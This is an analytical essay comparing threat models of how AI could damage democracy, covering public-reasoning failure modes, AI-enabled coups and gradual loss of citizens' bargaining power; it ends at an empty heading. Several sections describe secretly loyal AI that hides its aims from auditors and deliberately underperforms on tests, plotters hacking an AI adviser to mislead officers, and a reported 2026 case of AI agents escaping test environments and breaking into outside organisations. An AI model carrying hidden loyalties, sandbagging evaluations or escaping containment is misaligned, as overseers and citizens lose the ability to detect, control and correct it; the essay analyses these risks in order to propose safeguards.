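# How AI could damage democratic institutions and public reasoning: the main threat models compared

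## What the threat models are and what they say AI could damage

Voters now ask artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots about candidates, and campaigns use them to draft messages. Public agencies use AI to sort applications, and police forces use it to search camera footage for faces. Political scientists, AI researchers and advocacy groups have tried to work out how such uses could damage democratic government. The Living Library's *AI and democracy* reports that the organisation Power for Democracies collected 144 threats from ten existing frameworks.

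Most of the worries concern large language models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as AI models trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as writing, translating or summarising. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model each time it makes a mistake, until the model produces fluent text. People then rate the model's answers, and developers train it further to give the kind of answer the raters preferred. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with a chat window. An AI agent can also use a computer and carry out long tasks with little human oversight. For example, a chatbot can draft a letter to a regulator, while an agent could look up every open consultation, write a thousand letters and send them.

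### Capture and degradation

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, with which capabilities, and what could stop it. Bengio and colleagues use the related term "threat modelling" for the search for weak points in an AI system. Courts, elections and a free press exist partly to stop abuses, so a threat model for political institutions must also explain why these safeguards would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same standard to arguments about concentrated power. It says that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that the argument must also show how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections do not work. Many entries on the long lists of AI threats do not meet this standard. "Deepfakes", for instance, names a technique (AI-made audio or video of people saying or doing things they never said or did)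 without specifying who would use it, how it would damage institutions, or why safeguards would fail.

Threats to democracy fall roughly into two groups. In the first, capture, a person, group, government or company gains control of political institutions that are meant to answer to the public. Today, a president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to go along, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. If autonomous weapons and AI systems did most of their work, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about surveillance, policing and war.

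Degradation is a gradual decline in the public's ability to learn what is true, argue about it and correct mistakes. Suppose a newspaper reports that a mayor took a bribe. Within a day, a voter finds a recording that seems to confirm the story, another that seems to clear the mayor, and forty articles of unknown origin. Checking them all would take the whole weekend. Kreps and Kriner (2023) predicted in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that believing nothing would become a reasonable defence in such conditions, and that people who did not tune out altogether would rely more on party loyalty. The city's voters would then have lost a means of noticing and removing a corrupt mayor, even though nobody had taken over the city.

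### How a democracy corrects itself

Democracies recover from a bad decision when the people harmed by it can find out about it, object, and get it changed. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop with three stages, drawing on political science of the 1960s. In the input stage, citizens send demands and information to institutions by voting, suing, protesting, commenting on draft rules or contacting an office. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts, regulators and caseworkers weigh this input and decide. In the feedback stage, institutions publish their decisions and reasons in a form that people can understand, contest and use the next time they vote or complain.

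The stages have to connect, as a small example shows. A city agency proposes to cut a night bus. Nurses who work late write in, the agency counts passengers, and it publishes a decision to run the bus only at weekends. A nurse who reads that the agency counted passengers in August, when half the hospital was on leave, has grounds to appeal. This way of correcting the decision fails if machine-written letters bury the nurses' letters, if the agency relied on software that gives no usable reasons, or if the agency no longer needs to care what nurses think.

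Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use this loop to place seven failure modes.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Place on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similarly trained models, and the range of arguments in public debate narrows. | Public beliefs, which shape input |
| Belief reinforcement | A chatbot that adapts to its user and tends to agree hardens the views the user already holds. | Public beliefs, which shape input |
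| Congested bureaucracy | People with AI tools send agencies more plausible comments, appeals and requests than staff can read. | Processing |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes far cheaper to produce than to check, so corrections come too late. | Processing |
| Unauditable authority | Officials and companies decide through AI systems whose reasoning courts, auditors and citizens cannot reconstruct. | Accountability, where decisions return to the public |
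| Normative centralization | A government that buys a model also imports the value judgements its developer wrote into the model's rules. | Authority over how institutions decide |
| Power concentration | As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, institutions depend less on citizens and more on whoever controls the AI. | Mainly the link from processing to feedback, but also the other stages |

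The placing is rough, and the authors call the loop a simplification. An epistemic flood, for example, burdens journalists and platforms long before anything reaches a government office. The authors also don't assume that the loop worked well before AI. Organised and wealthy groups have always found it easier to be heard, and the authors claim that AI can make this worse. They hold that all seven failures are already visible to some degree, but the evidence is uneven. For the flood, it includes real cases of fake recordings, while much of the case for power concentration rests on history, such as the weak accountability of states funded by oil instead of broad taxation.

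AI can also help the loop work. Kreps and Kriner give the example of a citizen asking a chatbot how to get through a complicated bureaucracy. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) pairs each danger it discusses with an opportunity, such as automated fact-checking or help in finding common ground. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) accept that AI agents can be part of the solution but argue that citizens should still set the agenda, form a common will and make the final choice themselves. In their view, these activities are valuable because citizens do them, so a society that delegates them loses that value even if the decisions turn out well.

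### Why an obedient model can still do harm

Much safety research aims at alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They note that these humans can be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters a great deal for democracy, because a model that faithfully serves its user will do so even if that user wants to stay in office after losing an election.

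AI could also do damage when its users mean no harm. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public-comment process in which identity checks stop almost everyone from filing under a false name, but everybody writes with AI. Officials used to take a well-argued letter as a rough sign that the writer knew and cared about the matter. They can no longer do so when every letter is well argued, even though no single letter breaks a rule. An earlier draft of the paper, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), contrasts one toxic output, which a developer can deal with inside the model, with a million coherent, policy-compliant submissions that overwhelm an agency.

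That February draft states flatly that such risks persist even if researchers solve alignment. The March 2026 version is more careful and more convincing. It attributes congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood and power concentration to cost and scale, which remain however well a model behaves. Belief homogenization, belief reinforcement and normative centralization come partly from alignment methods themselves. Training on human ratings makes a model polite and safe, but it also narrows the range of ideas the model expresses and rewards agreement with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. A model's specification or constitution, the written rules for its behaviour, carries the developer's values into every office that uses the model without changing those rules. For unauditable authority, research could help establish whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it computed, but millions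 of decisions would still be too many to review one by one, and trade secrets would still keep auditors out. Alignment also helps somewhat against epistemic flood, since a model that refuses to imitate a politician's voice prevents the crudest fakes.

Better training does not settle who gets a hearing, because that is a political question. A model aligned with society as a whole might refuse to add to a flood of letters, but it would then have to turn away a citizen with a legitimate letter because too many others had already written theirs, and somebody would have to set that limit.

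### Six features for comparison

Two threats can use the same technology but require different responses. Six features help distinguish them: the actor, the actor's intent, the capability required, speed, visibility and reversibility.

The actor may be a president, a company, a foreign intelligence service or many unconnected people, and whoever it is may or may not intend the damage. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that after the 2020 US election, coordinated activists flooded local election offices with public-records requests, and jurisdictions such as Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. Cheap AI writing tools could cause the same overload if thousands of citizens used them for their own honest purposes. Rules against coordinated abuse, which might reach the activists, would not prevent this.

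How capable AI must be for a threat to arise affects both when it could arise and what evidence is available. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the mechanisms they describe can operate with current systems and without full automation of human work. Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, requires much more capable AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss to machine alternatives that outcompete people in almost all social functions. Researchers can look for the effects of today's tools in today's institutions, but they have to rely on history and theory to argue about much stronger systems, which makes those conclusions harder to check.

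The threats differ in speed. A coup can be over in days, while democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens the checks on its own power, usually takes years. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar distinction among threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. It separates decisive risks, which arrive as one sudden event, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

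Slow threats also tend to be harder to see, though fast ones can be hidden too. A hidden loyalty inside an AI system, for example, could go unnoticed for years and then take effect in an afternoon. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, expects that extreme concentration of power might come without a dramatic end to democracy. As Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises her view, law, elections and the threat of strikes could continue on paper but no longer have much effect. Slanted answers from chatbots are hard to detect for a different reason. When a newspaper slants a story, its rivals can point this out in public, but they can't see a private conversation with a chatbot.

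Whether a harm can be reversed depends largely on whether the people who want to undo it still have the means. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in a synthetic imitation of Joe Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The calls prompted a multistate investigation, and the institutions that could respond remained in place. At the other extreme, Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is "effectively irreversible" because the people who would need to reverse it no longer have work to withhold or pay taxes that the state depends on.

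### Where the two groups overlap

Dividing threats into capture and degradation is a convenient start, but some important threats do not fit neatly into either category. Political persuasion by AI harms public reasoning, which makes it a form of degradation. Yet someone usually directs it for a purpose, and it becomes more effective as models become more capable. Summerfield and colleagues judged in 2024 that language models could produce persuasive messages at "a roughly human level". By March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cited several studies suggesting that AI can outperform human persuaders. Threats from cheap, low-quality content do not depend on model capability in this way.

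Citizen leverage is the pressure people can put on rulers because rulers need their work, taxes, service or consent. Losing it may leave a few people in control, which resembles capture, but this can happen without anyone plotting or wanting it. Firms may replace workers one department at a time because machines cost less, and employers who keep their workers may lose business to those who don't.

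Other writers have therefore divided the threats differently. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish epistemic impacts, on citizens' ability to make informed choices; material impacts, on elections and other democratic machinery; and foundational impacts, on the principles underlying democracy. In the Journal of Democracy, Danielle Allen and E. Glen Weyl name two dangers, the collapse of democratic control over key state functions and the concentration of power in a few hands, both forms of capture. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* separates capture from degradation most sharply. It argues that deepfakes and bots manipulate information within a system whose balance of power stays broadly the same, while surveillance, automated work and autonomous weapons change that balance. The distinction is useful but probably too sharp, because citizens who cannot establish what their government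 is doing have already lost some power over it. Capture and degradation are best treated as two kinds of damage, both of which a single threat can cause.

### How the debate developed

Until 2023, most public concern was about deepfakes and automated text. In March 2022, early in Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video showed Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy calling for surrender. It was crude and quickly debunked, but the government had to divert attention from the war to refute it. In November 2022, ChatGPT made it possible for anyone to generate fluent text. Kreps and Kriner, writing in October 2023, called the potential consequences for democracy "immediate and severe". They feared above all that floods of generated content would mislead officials about what voters want and voters about what officials do. They did not think a threat to human existence from generative AI was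 plausibly imminent, or even necessarily plausible.

Observers then braced for the 2024 elections, held in countries with about half the world's population. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gave reasons to expect only small effects: mass persuasion is difficult, target audiences are hard to reach, and social and personal circumstances matter more to how people vote. After those elections, Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, urged shifting attention to longer-term risks, including a concentration of wealth and power that leaves only the appearance of democracy.

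Part of that shift had already happened. Kulveit and colleagues published their argument about gradual disempowerment in January 2025. Detailed work on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes the state using AI in place of human supporters, appeared the same year. Concern about information persisted. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a two-round survey of a European expert panel, 55% of the panel named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, 46% named disinformation, 41% named algorithmic discrimination and 32% named economic disruption. These figures reflect the concerns of one group of specialists and don't measure how likely each risk is.

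The newer accounts have also drawn criticism. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues present their failure modes as the specific institutional steps missing from the literature on gradual disempowerment, which takes a long historical view. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that many gradual scenarios are unrealistically simple because they assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out how societies adopt a technology.

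## Seizure of power by a small group using AI

In a coup, a small group takes control of a state by force or the threat of force. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. The plotters needed soldiers to occupy the ministries, officials to keep the offices running and workers to return to their jobs afterwards. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in established democracies.

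The AI they have in mind surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described such systems as far beyond those of the day, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. A companion post, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), compares AI takeover, in which misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself, with an AI-enabled coup, in which superhuman AI seizes power for the small group that controls it. Solving alignment would not remove the danger of a coup, as with other misuse of obedient models. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, differs from both threats because it can happen without anyone seeking power.

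### Why plotters need other people

Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. AI could weaken this check by reducing the number of people needed. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs 100 officers to carry out illegal orders, and each officer independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI takes over most of their work and the president needs only five officers, each as likely to refuse as before, the chance that all comply rises to about 77%.

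The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), treats a coup as a coordination problem among officers. Each officer wants to avoid ending up on the losing side or fighting soldiers of the same army, so the choice depends on what other officers seem likely to do. If most of them expect the coup to succeed, they go along with it even if they dislike it, which makes it succeed. This is why plotters so often seize a broadcasting station and announce that they are already in control.

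The calculation changes if officers watch the same signals. Suppose half of all attempts look promising, and in those each officer refuses with probability 1%. The other half look doomed, and in those each refuses with probability 9%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that all 100 officers comply rises from 0.6% to about 18%. For five officers it is 79%, hardly different from before. A large number of officers therefore gives less protection than the simpler calculation suggests, and the president gains less by replacing most of them with machines. Plotters also don't need everyone to comply, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

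AI could change what officers expect to happen in a coup, as well as how many officers a coup needs. In one of the report's scenarios, most of an army's staff use the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and its outcome is already decided. These messages would serve the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured station, but each officer would receive them privately from a source they trust.

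If AI systems replace the officers, decisions to obey or refuse are no longer even partly independent of each other. A hundred copies of one model, given the same order in the same circumstances, will probably all comply or all refuse. A model that reliably refused illegal orders could be a stronger barrier to a seizure of power than 100 wavering officers, but any flaw in it would be present in every copy.

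### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups easier: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

The paper argues that developers are unlikely to make AI blindly loyal to a leader by default, since there will be pressure against it, especially in armies, where many people will want systems to follow the law. But leaders like obedient staff even when they have no plans to seize power, and a crisis can cut short the debate over whom AI should obey. In one scenario, an army facing a rival buys robots in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants them to obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. The right answer is sometimes unclear. In a constitutional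 crisis, for instance, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may lack the information to judge between them.

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while furthering someone else's interests. The authors think executives at leading AI companies are the most likely to introduce such a loyalty, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try. If AI does most of the work of building new AI, a loyalty in a company's internal systems could pass to later systems and eventually reach those that an army buys. In 2025 the authors judged that the deception researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. They expect this to become easier if a few executives can direct AI systems that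 do research without human colleagues watching. Detection should improve too, and they leave open whether hiding loyalties or detecting them will improve more. They worry that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its models and training data.

Exclusive access matters because AI that everyone can use also helps those who would resist a coup. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. A few people could come to control these copies in two ways. First, the number of leading developers may fall, because training costs keep rising, AI that speeds up AI research may let the leader pull away, and a government may merge competing projects on security grounds. Second, fewer people within each developer may have access. Many employees now need the strongest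 models for their work. If AI replaces them, a chief executive might be one of the few people left with full access, and could ask for that access to be unmonitored.

These developments reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI engineers obey every instruction can have them build a secret loyalty into the next model. A president with the best AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army and whether those systems would support a coup. A secretly loyal model can also do poor work for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person nearly exclusive access to its full abilities even though others use the same product.

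The report combines all of this in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The United States merges its AI development into one project under a director, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. An AI system that nobody else can use advises him to make every later model secretly loyal to him, and he does. The army deploys these models because no outside body has AI good enough to detect the secret loyalty. During a foreign crisis, the director sends combat robots to surround the White House. Each step in the scenario depends on the previous one going unnoticed or unopposed.

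### Paths to power

Four of the report's paths involve military AI. In the simplest, an army adopts a bad command structure in which robots obey one person, and that person orders a coup. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If armies keep that design but remove the operators, no one will be responsible for refusing illegal orders.

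The robots could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The army may test them carefully when it buys them, but this could be too late if the AI that designed them already had a hidden loyalty and worked hard to get them past the tests.

A plotter could also hack military systems that are otherwise sound, disabling some and taking control of others. Breaking into enough of them at once seems unlikely, but the paper argues that one developer's AI might design most of an army's systems and reuse the same software, so a few flaws would give access to many of them.

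The remaining military path is to build a private army, which does not depend on robots in the existing army. This is slow and visible today because it takes many people, but a company with automated factories and general-purpose robots could do it faster and with fewer witnesses. In the report's example, a government tries to break up an enormously rich AI company as a monopoly, and the chief executive has the company's robots build tiny drones to attack military and government leaders. This path requires the most new technology because it assumes an industrial base that no company has.

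Advanced AI could also help a leader seize power by an older method, democratic backsliding that goes so far that nobody can remove the leader from office. Political scientists call this an executive coup, a self-coup or an *autogolpe*. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson calls the concept fuzzy because people may not agree that such a coup has happened until near the end of a long process. Exclusive access to AI could help a leader find legal loopholes, choose opponents to prosecute and plan campaigns. The leader would need no soldiers, human or robotic, until late in the process, and much of the early work can be lawful.

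A group that seized power in one country might then try to extend its control to others. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI.

### Estimates of the probability

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, arrives this century, and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that both assumptions hold would get an overall figure of about 9% from these scenarios.

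Scenarios in which a head of government takes part make up most of that 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that depend on a company leader alone add up to about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that a government is well placed to notice one of its own companies gathering too much power, and could step in.

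Heads of government have advantages that company executives lack. They often already command the armed forces, so they have a legitimate reason to ask that military AI obey them, and they can demand access to the strongest systems in the name of national security. If a president allies with a company, the government that might have stopped the company becomes its partner.

In the autocracy route, a ruler who already controls a state overtakes the democracies rather than staging a coup, so rules that prevent an American president or executive from misusing AI would do little to stop it. China is the obvious candidate. Avi Parrack, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in October 2026, estimates that the US is a few months ahead in AI research and has about nine times as much computing power. He warns that China could erase much of the research lead by stealing models or copying trade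 secrets. China would still lack the chips to run as many copies, though, which makes a sudden overtaking harder while the gap in computing power lasts.

The exact figure of 23% should not carry much weight. As nonplus explains, the ranges are wide, and the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can be used to check whether the guesses are consistent with each other, but it can't replace the missing evidence, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. The ranking of the routes is more useful because others can examine the reason for it, which is that a company has a government above it, while a head of government often has no comparable authority.

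### Could a company do it alone?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how a government could lose its ability to stop a company. AI can discover so many software flaws that people already use it to find and repair them. In time, auditors may need AI to catch AI-run fraud, and police may need it to stop intelligent drones. If one company's AI becomes far better than everyone else's, the police and the army may have to rely on that company for protection, including protection from its own products. Cotra imagines having to "rely entirely on Claude", Anthropic's AI model, "to protect ourselves from Claude".

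The company could use this position in two ways. It could make its AI loyal to the company and sell it to the government, which would then resemble a state staffed by foreign double agents. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

Rival companies are the obvious check on a small group using AI to seize power, but Cotra argues that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI greatly accelerates AI research. She reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If a year's progress took only a month, a company three months behind would be three years behind at the old pace. Her argument depends heavily on how much progress will accelerate and for how long, both of which are uncertain.

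She and nonplus disagree less than their emphasis suggests. A government that acts early doesn't need better AI than the company, because it can arrest executives, seize data centres or cut off their electricity. Companies also start far behind. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, points out that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. But officials might not notice in time. Forethought warns that company leaders might conceal how capable their internal systems are, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. The low figure for companies acting alone seems reasonable if progress leaves officials many months to notice and react, but it is probably too low if the decisive part takes a few weeks inside one company.

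A reader who commented on Cotra's essay thought nationalisation was more likely, with the executive branch deciding how companies train their models and when they release them. This would remove the danger from an independent company, but it would also give a head of government much of the access considered dangerous in the coup argument. Competition between companies would offer little protection if a president could command all of them.

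### What current systems show

The best evidence concerns hacking. Parrack writes in Forethought's newsletter that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public portal for Australian health statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

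AI agents can therefore break into real organisations, and a leading developer failed to contain them. But Parrack's list of targets does not include a military command system, and a coup by hacking would require control of many such systems at once. Nothing in the incidents suggests that the agents were secretly loyal to anyone, either. Agents that misbehave in this way would be a poor tool for a careful plotter, who needs them to follow orders exactly and keep them secret. A coup's chances depend most on how much stronger the attacker's AI is than the defender's. As long as several companies sell systems of similar strength, defenders can use comparable tools to find the same flaws first.

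Militaries have begun to automate some limited roles. Stefan Torges, also writing for Forethought, describes the "loyal wingman" model, in which one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones. The drones replace human pilots who could have questioned or refused an order. Newer designs give a lead drone a broad task, such as suppressing air defences in an area, and let it direct the others, which moves the human one level further up the chain of command. Torges argues that the danger grows as fewer people control a decisive share of the force, so it could become serious long before an army is fully automated.

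The break-ins of 2026 support only one part of the argument, and the rest is still conjecture. Armies have not handed a decisive share of their force to autonomous systems, and the leading company does not have the overwhelming lead that several of the paths require. It is also unknown whether anyone could hide a loyalty in an AI system from well-equipped auditors. These gaps do not refute the argument, because it is a forecast about future systems.

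### Objections and replies

In an interview, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked Hadshar whether the argument requires extreme assumptions about how fast AI will improve. Some of the paths do require them. A secret arms build-up or a mass hack needs one group to have far better AI than everyone else, which is hard to imagine without very rapid progress. But a bad command structure could allow a seizure of power without such a lead. If several equally strong companies supply an army's robots, and all the robots obey the president, the president can still use them to seize power. Because this path depends on how the command structure is designed, it deserves attention even from people who expect slow progress.

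Human soldiers are a stronger obstacle to a coup than the scenarios sometimes suggest, and automating part of the army would weaken that obstacle without removing it. Forethought accepts that mature democracies rarely see even attempted military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but replies that a plotter needs to control only part of the force. However, the battalions that carried out past coups succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside. A president with a few thousand robots would also need the human units to stand aside, and these might be more willing to fire on machines than on fellow soldiers.

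Laws and courts are also obstacles, but a court's ruling has effect only if the people with weapons follow it. Training AI to obey the law would help, but it raises the question of whose interpretation of the law counts. In an example Davidson gives in Forethought's newsletter, a general orders an automated armoured corps to secure the Capitol and shows the AI controlling it a memorandum that says the deployment is lawful. The memorandum comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. The AI finds the memorandum's reasoning unsound, but doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. Obeying may help a coup, but refusing would mean putting its own judgement above that of a legitimate legal authority, which people may not want armed machines to do.

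Capable robots may take much longer to develop than software, because factories, supply chains and field tests take time, and matching people at every physical task requires considerable technical progress. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but a low price does not make a robot reliable in combat. Slow progress in robotics would delay the military paths to seizing power, perhaps by many years, but would do little to stop an executive coup, which depends on strategy, surveillance and legal work, or a plot that deceives human officers through their AI adviser.

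### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends rules against using AI for coups, technical measures to enforce them, and wider access to information and capabilities so that no small group gets too far ahead. Developers would write the rules into model specifications and government contracts, and test whether their models follow them. The table matches the main proposals to the paths they address.

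| Path | Proposal from Forethought | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one leader | Divide control so that no one person can direct enough systems for a coup, for example by requiring several senior officials to approve an order. | Leaders dislike limits on their own command. |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Buy from several independent developers and audit models for hidden aims. | Auditors may lack access or equally strong AI. |
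| A plotter hacks military AI | Use the strongest AI to repair weaknesses before deploying autonomous systems widely. | Defenders need that AI before attackers use it. |
| A group builds a force in secret | Put AI weapons research under the oversight of several government bodies. | Automation leaves fewer people who could report it. |
| Conventional coup or backsliding | Bar partisan use of government AI and share strategic AI with legislators and auditors. | Ordinary political work and preparation for a power grab can look alike. |

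80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that spreading powerful AI widely also carries risks, which need to be weighed carefully against the benefits. As a compromise, the coup report proposes sharing the most dangerous capabilities only with a larger circle of employees, auditors and officials. Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and have a third party check both requirements. She is less keen on keeping several companies level, because a close race leaves less time for safety work.

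Torges, in Forethought's newsletter, draws on the control of nuclear weapons, which already put overwhelming force in very few hands. Nuclear states confirm that orders are genuine and limit how much of the force any single compromised point can reach. They also check the orders themselves, for example by requiring more than one person to agree. Commanders have good reason to want the first two safeguards, which protect their own control, but they often resist the checks on their orders that would stop a commander from staging a coup.

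A leader who already holds power could try to remove any of these safeguards, but Forethought gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms on its own, although it can put the supplier under pressure, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Other powerful people may defend arrangements that protect them. Some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder could prevent many attempts. Forethought also hopes that leaders will agree to limits because none of them knows who will later be in a position to take over. This argument is stronger for most legislators, generals and executives than for a sitting president or the head of the leading AI company, who can already guess that it might be them.

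## Loss of citizens' bargaining power when their work is no longer needed

Citizens could lose their influence over government without anyone plotting a coup, if the government no longer needed what they provide. A state that depends on its people for work, taxes and military service has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues draw here on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states towards more responsive institutions. States needed skilled workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight in mass armies, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

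On this view, people influence the state openly, by voting or protesting, and also just by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, but that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

### A strike in two economies

Suppose half of a country's workers go on strike and demand a change that would cost the state 10% of its revenue. If labour supplies 60% of that revenue, the strike costs the state 30%. Giving in is cheaper, so the ruler concedes. If labour supplies only 10% of revenue because AI companies pay most of the taxes, the same strike costs 5%, so the ruler refuses. Even if every worker joined, the strike would cost no more than the concession.

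Workers win when their labour supplies more than 20% of revenue, whether the figure is 60% or 25%, and lose below that level. Citizens who judged their strength by past strikes might therefore notice no change for years and then find that strikes had stopped working. They could still win smaller demands, since a ruler who stands to lose 5% of revenue would rather grant a demand that costs 3%.

This calculation leaves out votes, courts and violence. A government that refuses may lose the next election, a court may order it to pay or order the strikers back to work, and either side may use force. The example also treats all workers alike. The engineers who keep the power grid running might supply a tiny part of the state's revenue, yet their strike could shut down the data centres that supply the rest. Such workers would keep a great deal of leverage until machines could replace them, though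 they might use it to raise their own pay rather than to benefit the public.

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy, where people steer production as workers who can turn down a job and customers who can turn down a product. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines do most of the work, wages shrink, and customers lose much of their say over what firms make.

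Competition from cheaper rivals is only one reason for firms to replace workers with AI. A person takes years to train, while copying an AI system takes only more computing power. Firms that employ people must also observe minimum wages and pay social contributions, and few comparable rules apply to software. Automation can also speed up when students avoid a profession they think AI will take over, because the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to automate it.

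People might live comfortably on dividends or state payments in a fast-growing economy but have little say in its direction. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid households for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though total output keeps rising.

Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat beliefs and customs as things that spread from person to person and need human hosts to survive. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their communities fail. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep such an ideology going without a thriving community. An early and mostly harmless case began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney.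 Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Users could then easily get models from other companies to behave similarly. The case shows a pattern passing from one AI model to another, but people did most of the spreading, so it doesn't show that a culture can run without them.

Culture affects bargaining power because people have to agree that they share a grievance before they can strike or vote over it. Agreeing may be harder if they learn about public life mostly through AI systems that narrow the range of arguments they hear.

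As AI produces more of the economy's output, taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages as a source of state revenue. AI also takes over the work of soldiers and of officials, who today can apply a harsh rule leniently or object to it. Laws that AI systems help to draft and interpret may grow so complicated that citizens can't use them without an AI system of their own.

A loss in one of these areas makes losses in the others more likely. Imagine an insurance company that replaces its claims staff with AI because a competitor has done so. The former staff pay less income tax while the company pays more tax on its profits, so the finance ministry becomes more attentive to what the company wants. The company can also afford more lobbyists. The local newspaper loses subscribers among the people who lost their jobs and lets its own reporters go, so fewer residents hear about the next tax change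 that makes automation even cheaper. The insurer wants to stay in business, the ministry wants revenue, and the newspaper wants to cover its costs, so citizens lose power even though nobody intends it.

Competition can cause this loss of bargaining power without anyone conspiring, and it presses on governments as well as firms. A government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its neighbours. Attempts to fix problems in one area can also strain another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but people who used to fund the state now live on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have "economic leverage over humans", instead of citizens having leverage over the state.

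### The intelligence curse

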